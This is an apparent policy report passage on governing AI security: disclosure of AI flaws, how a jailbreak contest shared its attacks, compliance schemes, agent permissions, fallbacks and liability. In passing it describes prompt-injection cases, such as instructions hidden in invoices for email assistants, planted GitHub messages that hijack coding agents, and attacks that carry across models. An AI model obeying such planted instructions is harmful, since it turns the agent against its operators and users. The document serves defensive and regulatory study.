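Reports of AI-found bugs may make AI flaws harder to report, because the same people have to handle both. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the subject in July, and more than 700 people registered. Participants described a sharp rise in their workload, with many duplicates and false reports. Daniel Larson of the US agency CISA said it was increasingly difficult to work out who should receive a report. A report of a prompt injection that affects three companies would join the same queue and take longer to assess than most.

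### How a contest divided up its attacks

Dziemian and colleagues distributed the data from Gray Swan's 2026 contest in a way that shows how developers and governments can share working attacks without publishing them all.

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| Each participating company | Attacks on its own models and on open-weight models |
| British and American government institutes | All the data |
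| The public | Testing software without most of the attack texts, and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model |

They also offered to run the complete benchmark for others on request, so a developer could learn how its model performed without receiving its competitors' attacks.

This policy keeps one company's weaknesses from its rivals and limits how many people could leak the texts, but it also withholds some of the most useful attacks. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, yet a company with a weaker model did not receive them unless somebody had also used them against its own model or an open-weight one. The government institutes could recognise such a case and choose to warn the company.

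The public release also protects some users better than others. Dziemian and colleagues chose the 95 Qwen attacks because none had worked on any closed model in the tests. That choice was sensible for customers of Anthropic or OpenAI, but it did not protect firms that run Qwen. The release did give independent researchers real attacks to study, which they would otherwise have had to produce themselves.

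The arrangement was easier to set up than a general disclosure centre would be, because Gray Swan knew which models each attack targeted and the companies had joined the project before anyone found a flaw. Guan, by contrast, had to approach each company separately and accept whatever process it offered.

### Whether AI flaws need a process of their own

Many security specialists would say that existing practice needs only small changes. HackerOne, which has a commercial interest, argues that companies can extend their current disclosure programmes to AI. There is good evidence for this view. EchoLeak received a CVE, and prompt injection has its own class in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. By mid-November 2026, *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, listed 29 vulnerabilities in that class.

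The Claude Code bug supports the view almost completely, because it had an owner, a fix and a version number. The conflicting scores and Red Hat's delay were real problems, but such problems also occur with ordinary software.

Guan's attack supports it more than one might expect. Under existing practice, the companies could have issued three CVEs, which would have warned people on old versions even though the repairs were partial, but they didn't. Other developers could also have checked, from a general description and without seeing Guan's wording, whether their own agents combined strangers' text with secret keys.

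Companies can treat such flaws as ordinary vulnerabilities when they want to. In August 2026, Novee presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each of which could start with a single message planted on GitHub. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that the weakness lay mainly in the software around the models. Anthropic issued several patches and eventually the CVE for the Hugging Face bug. Google gave its flaw the maximum score of 10.0 and changed which content its agent trusts when it runs unattended. OpenAI secured its own code repository and documented the danger, but customers with similar setups may still be vulnerable. These responses suggest that "doomed to fail" is too strong a description of existing practice, at least where a company can remove a permission or block an outbound route.

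The view fails for attacks that depend on exact wording, as many in the Gray Swan contests did. A CVE for one of them would have the same problem as a report under the Cyber Resilience Act, since a general description would not help other developers and the full text would help attackers. A trusted party has to hold the text, test it on other companies' models enough times to get a reliable result, and tell the companies whose models are vulnerable. The CVE Program names vulnerabilities but has no laboratory for testing them.

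## What proposals for AI security rules would require

Coordinated disclosure starts only after somebody finds a flaw. Several proposals would make organisations prepare before then, but they differ on which organisations to cover and who should check them. In 2019 Marcus Comiter set out one of the first, "AI Security Compliance", in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*.

### Comiter's compliance programmes

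Comiter borrowed the idea from the payment-card industry, which has its own security standard, PCI. An organisation would have duties at three stages.

1. Before building an AI system, it checks whether AI suits the task. It weighs the system's value, the ease of an attack, the likely damage, the cost of doing without AI and the alternatives. The answer can be full use, use under human supervision or no use.
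2. While building and running the system, it guards datasets and models as carefully as passwords and watches for people who seem to be testing attacks.
3. It prepares for successful attacks by writing a response plan and mapping which of its systems share a dataset or model.

The rules would apply to government agencies, companies that sell AI to them, and private uses in which an attack could do severe public harm, such as self-driving cars. Compliance would be optional elsewhere, to avoid disrupting innovation. Each sector's regulators would check compliance and decide the penalties, though Comiter suggested leniency for companies that had made an honest effort.

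An office email assistant would probably fall into the optional group, no matter how many firms used it. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap because it also sorts systems mainly by purpose.

Comiter thought attacks on AI differed so much from ordinary hacking that "a robust IT department and 90-letter passwords won't save the day". That fairly describes prompt injection, but the attackers in the Drift and LiteLLM thefts used stolen credentials, and a good IT department could have done a great deal to stop them.

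### Whether attacks on AI need new laws

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. The participants, by contrast, mostly wanted to extend existing cybersecurity practice and law to AI.

The workshop saw no need at that time to amend American anti-hacking law. Much of the main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether someone accessed a computer without authorisation, but many attacks on AI don't require this. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction for a firm's email assistant in an invoice, which anyone is allowed to send. Another part of the Act prohibits damaging a computer, but it defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and tricking an assistant into forwarding a letter leaves the original intact.

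Musser and colleagues still advised against a new offence of "AI hacking". They thought other laws probably covered malicious attacks already, and feared that a broad offence would criminalise harmless behaviour. They noted elsewhere in the report that it is hard to tell an attack on a face-recognition system from a person wearing sunglasses.

The advice to wait before creating a new offence still looks sound for the breaches of 2025 and 2026, which mostly involved stolen credentials, a familiar crime. The case for waiting is weaker for prompt injection, since criminals now sell tools for it. But a new offence would do little to protect firms whose AI assistants are vulnerable, especially when nobody can identify the attacker.

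### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), studies seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then outlines four ways to improve security at companies that develop advanced AI models. The table adds Comiter's scheme for comparison.

| Scheme | Who checks | Cost of failure | Who stays outside |
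|---|---|---|---|
| Comiter's compliance programmes | Regulators for each sector | Left to the regulators | Lower-risk private uses |
| Enforced standards | Government inspectors and testers | Fines, suspended operations, public naming | Companies that don't develop models |
| Authorisation for federal use | Accredited outside assessors; a federal office decides | Loss of federal business | Developers that don't sell to the government |
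| Industry certification | Outside auditors; an industry committee decides | Loss of the certificate, public naming | Developers that don't join |
| Self-regulation with government cooperation | No common inspector | Only what the market imposes | Any developer that prefers not to take part |

The first of the RAND models is the strictest. A new law would sort developers into three tiers by the computing power used to train their AI models. Developers in the top tier, above 10²⁶ operations, would have to plan for attacks by foreign states and let government specialists try to break in. Those in the lowest tier would certify themselves.

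Fines would start at about $100,000 for faults such as a late incident report. For a systemic failure, they might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $1 billion would reach its $20 million cap in two days. After that, only the threat of suspension would put pressure on the developer.

Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries seldom use their harshest penalties and usually start by agreeing a plan to fix the problem. Under their version for AI, a developer might have 30 days to correct a critical failure. That is reasonable for rebuilding a poor security programme but far too long for responding to a stolen key. The October LiteLLM attacker was testing one within hours.

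The two voluntary schemes would cost industry less but reach fewer companies. If the requirements for federal work were too strict, developers could give up the contracts. An industry body would have even less power, because existing industry-run schemes, including PCI, still depend on powers authorised by government, as Mitch and colleagues observe. Smaller businesses may struggle even with voluntary rules. Many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees say security requirements keep them out of American defence work.

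The three formal RAND schemes apply only to model developers, so they would not cover the companies whose tools and tokens attackers used in the Trivy, LiteLLM and Drift incidents. The strictest scheme would require larger developers to examine their own suppliers, but that would do little for a bank or dental practice using the same library.

MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) would instead have existing regulators oversee AI in their industries. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would extend its rules for medical software. Before deployment, a supplier would prepare an "assurance case", a documented argument supported by evidence that the system has certain safety or security properties in a particular setting.

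MITRE also wanted rules to cover how components interact, because complex software fails more often because of interactions than because of one broken part. The EchoLeak attack, for example, passed through gaps in several filters and through an approved Microsoft service. But an email assistant sold to clinics, banks and shops has no single sector regulator, and three regulators might examine the same product without comparing their findings.

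### An inventory of models and libraries

Compliance checks need specific duties to check against. The most widely supported duty is to keep an inventory of what an AI product contains. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together national cybersecurity agencies, published a list of minimum contents covering models, datasets, software, infrastructure and security measures. The list also includes any earlier models that a model was fine-tuned or distilled from, and the outside services the product uses. These entries add to the ordinary software inventory, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covered in July.

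The G7 list is voluntary. A binding version could require every commercial supplier of an AI product to give customers a machine-readable inventory and update it with each release. Suppliers would bear most of the cost, which may be high at first. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) reports that there are still few tools for producing standard AI inventories automatically.

A fair criticism of inventories is that they don't stop attacks. The G7 group itself writes that an inventory is "not sufficient" unless firms connect it to security advisories and tools that look for vulnerabilities. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) says AI inventories are still at an early stage in recording security information. A list of libraries also won't reveal poisoned training data, as *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) points out.

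An inventory is most useful in the hours after an attack becomes public. In March 2026, firms that did not know they had LiteLLM could have started replacing keys at once if they had kept an inventory. This would have reduced the harm but not prevented the compromise. An inventory would not have helped with EchoLeak, because Microsoft's customers already knew they used Copilot.

The G7 group considered adding an entry for how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out. A chatbot and an agent that can make payments may therefore have nearly identical inventories, although compromising the agent could do far more damage.

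### Narrow permissions that expire

Limits on what agents may do would have helped more. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an invented company whose purchasing agent can use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool gains the same access and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

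The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Operators should keep a register of agents and keys and refuse access to any not listed. A regulator could turn this into a rule that every credential used by an agent or its platform must be limited to a stated task and expire after 30 days. Operators would have more administrative work and occasional interruptions, and suppliers would have to offer permissions narrow enough to comply.

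This rule would probably have prevented the October LiteLLM compromise. The exposed master key would have expired months before the attacker used it, and a token limited to the agents' task would not have given the attacker control of every repository. If the March scan had run without access to LiteLLM's publishing keys, the poisoned Trivy scanner could not have taken them.

Access tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced the Drift theft but not prevented it, because customers wanted Drift to read some of their records. EchoLeak would have been even harder to limit this way, because Copilot must read both strangers' emails and internal documents to do its job. The most useful restriction would have been on where Copilot's answers could send data.

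The agencies propose matching the check to the stakes. A person should approve high-stakes actions, while agreement between several agents can be enough for moderate ones. This addresses the usual objection that a tightly restricted agent is not much use, and that people who must approve everything soon approve without reading. Relying on agreement between agents needs care, because if they all run on the same model, one planted instruction may lead them all to approve the same harmful action. Similarly, one thief with two tokens satisfied LiteLLM's two-person rule.

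### Withdrawing or replacing a component

The same guidance recommends that developers make it possible to return an agent to an earlier version known to work. A broader duty would require operators to be able to disconnect any model, library or outside service within an hour, and to show this in a yearly drill. Operators would have to keep old versions ready and have someone available outside office hours. Suppliers of hosted assistants would have to provide a way to switch them off, since customers cannot replace the copy of Copilot that Microsoft runs.

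This ability helps only once somebody knows what to disconnect. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens in one day, but by then the thefts had gone on for 12 days. The duty would have helped more against the Trivy attack if it had covered credentials as well as software. A company that had practised replacing all its keys at once might have avoided a changeover as slow as Aqua's.

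Returning to an old version can also bring back old flaws. The LiteLLM version that was free of the March malware, for example, had a SQL injection flaw. A firm therefore has good reason to check the old version for known vulnerabilities first and to use it only temporarily. If no old version is safe, the firm has to switch the product off and manage without it.

### A tested fallback

Comiter's response plans were meant for the complete failure of an AI system. In the report's example, Facebook's algorithms automatically removed 1.2 million of the 1.5 million known uploads of a video of the 2019 mass shooting in New Zealand, and the company used other methods for the remaining 300,000. If an attack had disabled the algorithms entirely, Facebook would have had to use those methods on five times as many videos. A fallback that works for ordinary mistakes may therefore have far too little capacity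 for a complete failure.

A hospital regulator could require each hospital to admit and treat patients one full day a year with its AI systems switched off. The hospital would pay for extra staff and for keeping them in practice. Many organisations would object that they adopted AI to avoid these costs. Regulators could reduce the costs by applying the rule only to essential services and accepting slower service during an AI failure. The Australian-led guidance likewise recommends designing systems so that some functions keep working when others fail.

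A duty to maintain a fallback could make firms more likely to withdraw an AI assistant quickly while they investigate an attack, because they could keep working without it. A fallback would not have prevented any of the thefts or recovered stolen data. It would help much more directly in an outage like CrowdStrike's.

A fallback must not depend on the component that has failed. For example, a firm might plan to switch from one company's model to another's, then discover during an attack that it reaches both through the same LiteLLM gateway.

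### A map of shared dependencies

Comiter wanted operators to map in advance which of their systems would be affected if a dataset or model were compromised. Each map would cover only one organisation, so someone has to combine them to find a weakness shared by a whole industry. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes how researchers already use inventories to trace vulnerabilities from one component to the products that depend on it.

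Financial firms in the EU already keep registers of their technology contracts, which show how many firms depend on the same cloud company. But a free library usually comes with no supply contract, so these registers could miss it. A better rule would have each firm in a critical sector send its regulator an inventory of its software every three months, including the tools it uses to build and test software. An inventory without those tools could include LiteLLM but omit Trivy, a security scanner.

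Firms would pay little extra if they already had inventories, but the regulator would need staff to reconcile thousands of inventories. The map would also be useful to attackers. Some of what it shows is already public, since anyone can look up LiteLLM's download figures or search open-source code for a vulnerable model. The names of the firms using each component are much more sensitive. A regulator could store those names separately and publish only totals.

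In March, such a map would only have shown how many firms were exposed, unless the regulator also used it to warn them. If it had included contact details, it could have replaced days of guessing from download counts and stolen archives. It would also have identified in advance the few suppliers that most needed protection.

### Stress tests of a shared failure

A map shows who depends on a component, but not what would happen if they all lost it at once. The Australian-led guidance recommends "chaos testing", in which developers deliberately disrupt parts of a system to see how the rest responds. This recommendation is aimed at individual agent systems, but a financial regulator could extend the idea to a sector by requiring the largest banks to rehearse the same event on the same day, such as the theft of every key held in their AI gateways.

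Some problems appear only in a joint test. Suppose a gateway supplier can help 50 customers a day replace their keys. A drill at one bank would go smoothly, but if 1,000 customers called on the same morning, the last would wait 20 days. The banks might also find they had all planned to hire the same security consultants.

A rehearsal would take staff time, and one run on live systems could itself cause an outage. Regulators can reduce this risk by using copies. A harder problem is that a test covers only the failures its designers imagined, and firms may prepare for the test instead of for an attack. Changing the scenario without notice would help, as would basing scenarios on real incidents, because few people would have imagined an attack that spread from a security scanner to an AI library.

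A stress test would not have stopped that chain. It would mainly have identified slow steps, such as Aqua's replacement of its credentials, and only firms that then fixed those steps would have suffered less harm.

### Testing groups of models for common weaknesses

Musser and colleagues urged governments to provide facilities for testing the security of AI models, not just write standards. To assess systemic risk, a laboratory would need to test models together. Before releasing a model, a large developer would have to let the laboratory test it against attacks that had already broken other companies' models. The laboratory could then use the SAR measure to estimate the smallest number of attacks that would break most of the models in the group.

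Gray Swan's transfer test needed about 39,000 runs to try the sampled attacks once on each of 15 models. To measure each attack's success rate reliably, the laboratory would have to repeat the attack many times, and it would have to start again whenever developers changed their models. The government would probably fund the laboratory, with developers covering the cost of giving it access to their models and of any delay to a release.

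Developers might train their models on the laboratory's attacks, so that the models score well without becoming much safer. The laboratory would therefore have to keep some attacks secret and continue inventing new ones. New attacks were far more effective than old ones in CAISI's test of a Claude agent. A secret collection of working attacks would also attract thieves, so each developer should receive only the attacks that work on its own models, roughly as Gray Swan arranged.

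This requirement would not have helped against the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM or Drift, because those attackers did not need to fool a model. It might have revealed the attack pattern that Aonan Guan found in three companies' coding agents, if the laboratory had tested complete agents and not just the models inside them. The case for the requirement rests more on the contests and the distillation experiments, which suggest what attackers could do, than on harm they have already done.

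### Required diversity of suppliers

One possible response to common weaknesses is to cap the share of a sector that uses any one model, as Geer and colleagues wanted to do for operating systems. The contest results are evidence against measuring diversity by brand name, because attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other companies' models too. Models from two brands may also have learned from the same teacher model or run in the same cloud.

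A cap could make some firms less safe. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Opus 4.5, so a regulator that moved half the firms from Opus to Gemini would have exposed them to many attacks that Opus resisted. Those firms would also have had to pay for the move.

Diversity works better against break-ins at a supplier. If Drift's customers had divided their business among ten unconnected companies, a thief who broke into one would have obtained about a tenth of the tokens, but all ten companies might still have used the same poisoned library.

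Regulators could start by requiring suppliers of critical services to disclose shared components and by making sure customers can leave a supplier. A cap would be easier to justify once joint tests had shown that two products fail independently.

### Liability and insurance

Legal liability would let suppliers decide how to prevent harm but make them pay when they failed. The draft SAFE AI Act takes this approach to models' unintended actions. A narrower rule would fit the LiteLLM and Trivy cases better. It would require a commercial supplier that knows a credential is exposed and fails to cancel it promptly to compensate customers for the resulting theft.

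Musser and colleagues describe several obstacles that such customers face under existing American law. They may have to prove that the supplier owed them a duty of care. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and contracts commonly disclaim responsibility for defects. Federal courts also won't hear a case unless the injury is sufficiently concrete. As a result, courts have rarely decided whether a company's security was good enough. The workshop's members nevertheless opposed a comprehensive liability law for AI vulnerabilities because they thought the legal issues were still too poorly understood. A rule about exposed credentials would avoid much of that uncertainty because a court wouldn't have to decide how well a model should resist attack.

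The supplier may not be able to pay. Insurance that explicitly covers AI is currently limited to about $50 million per customer. If all 2,500 organisations in CloudSEK's estimate had claimed against one such policy, they would have received an average of $20,000 each. Compulsory insurance would not solve this while insurers are unwilling to cover thousands of related claims, and it could drive small suppliers out of business.

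Liability can still change behaviour before a theft. The prospect of losing even $50 million might have persuaded LiteLLM to check that somebody had cancelled its master key, which would have cost almost nothing. Liability would have been less useful against EchoLeak, because Microsoft repaired the flaw and no customer is known to have lost anything. Volunteers who give their software away should be exempt from liability.

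The Federal Trade Commission could also act without waiting for customers to sue. Musser and colleagues suggest that it could accuse a company of deception for advertising a model as robust when it had foreseeable weaknesses. It is less certain that the commission could punish poor security as an unfair practice when the company has made no false claim.
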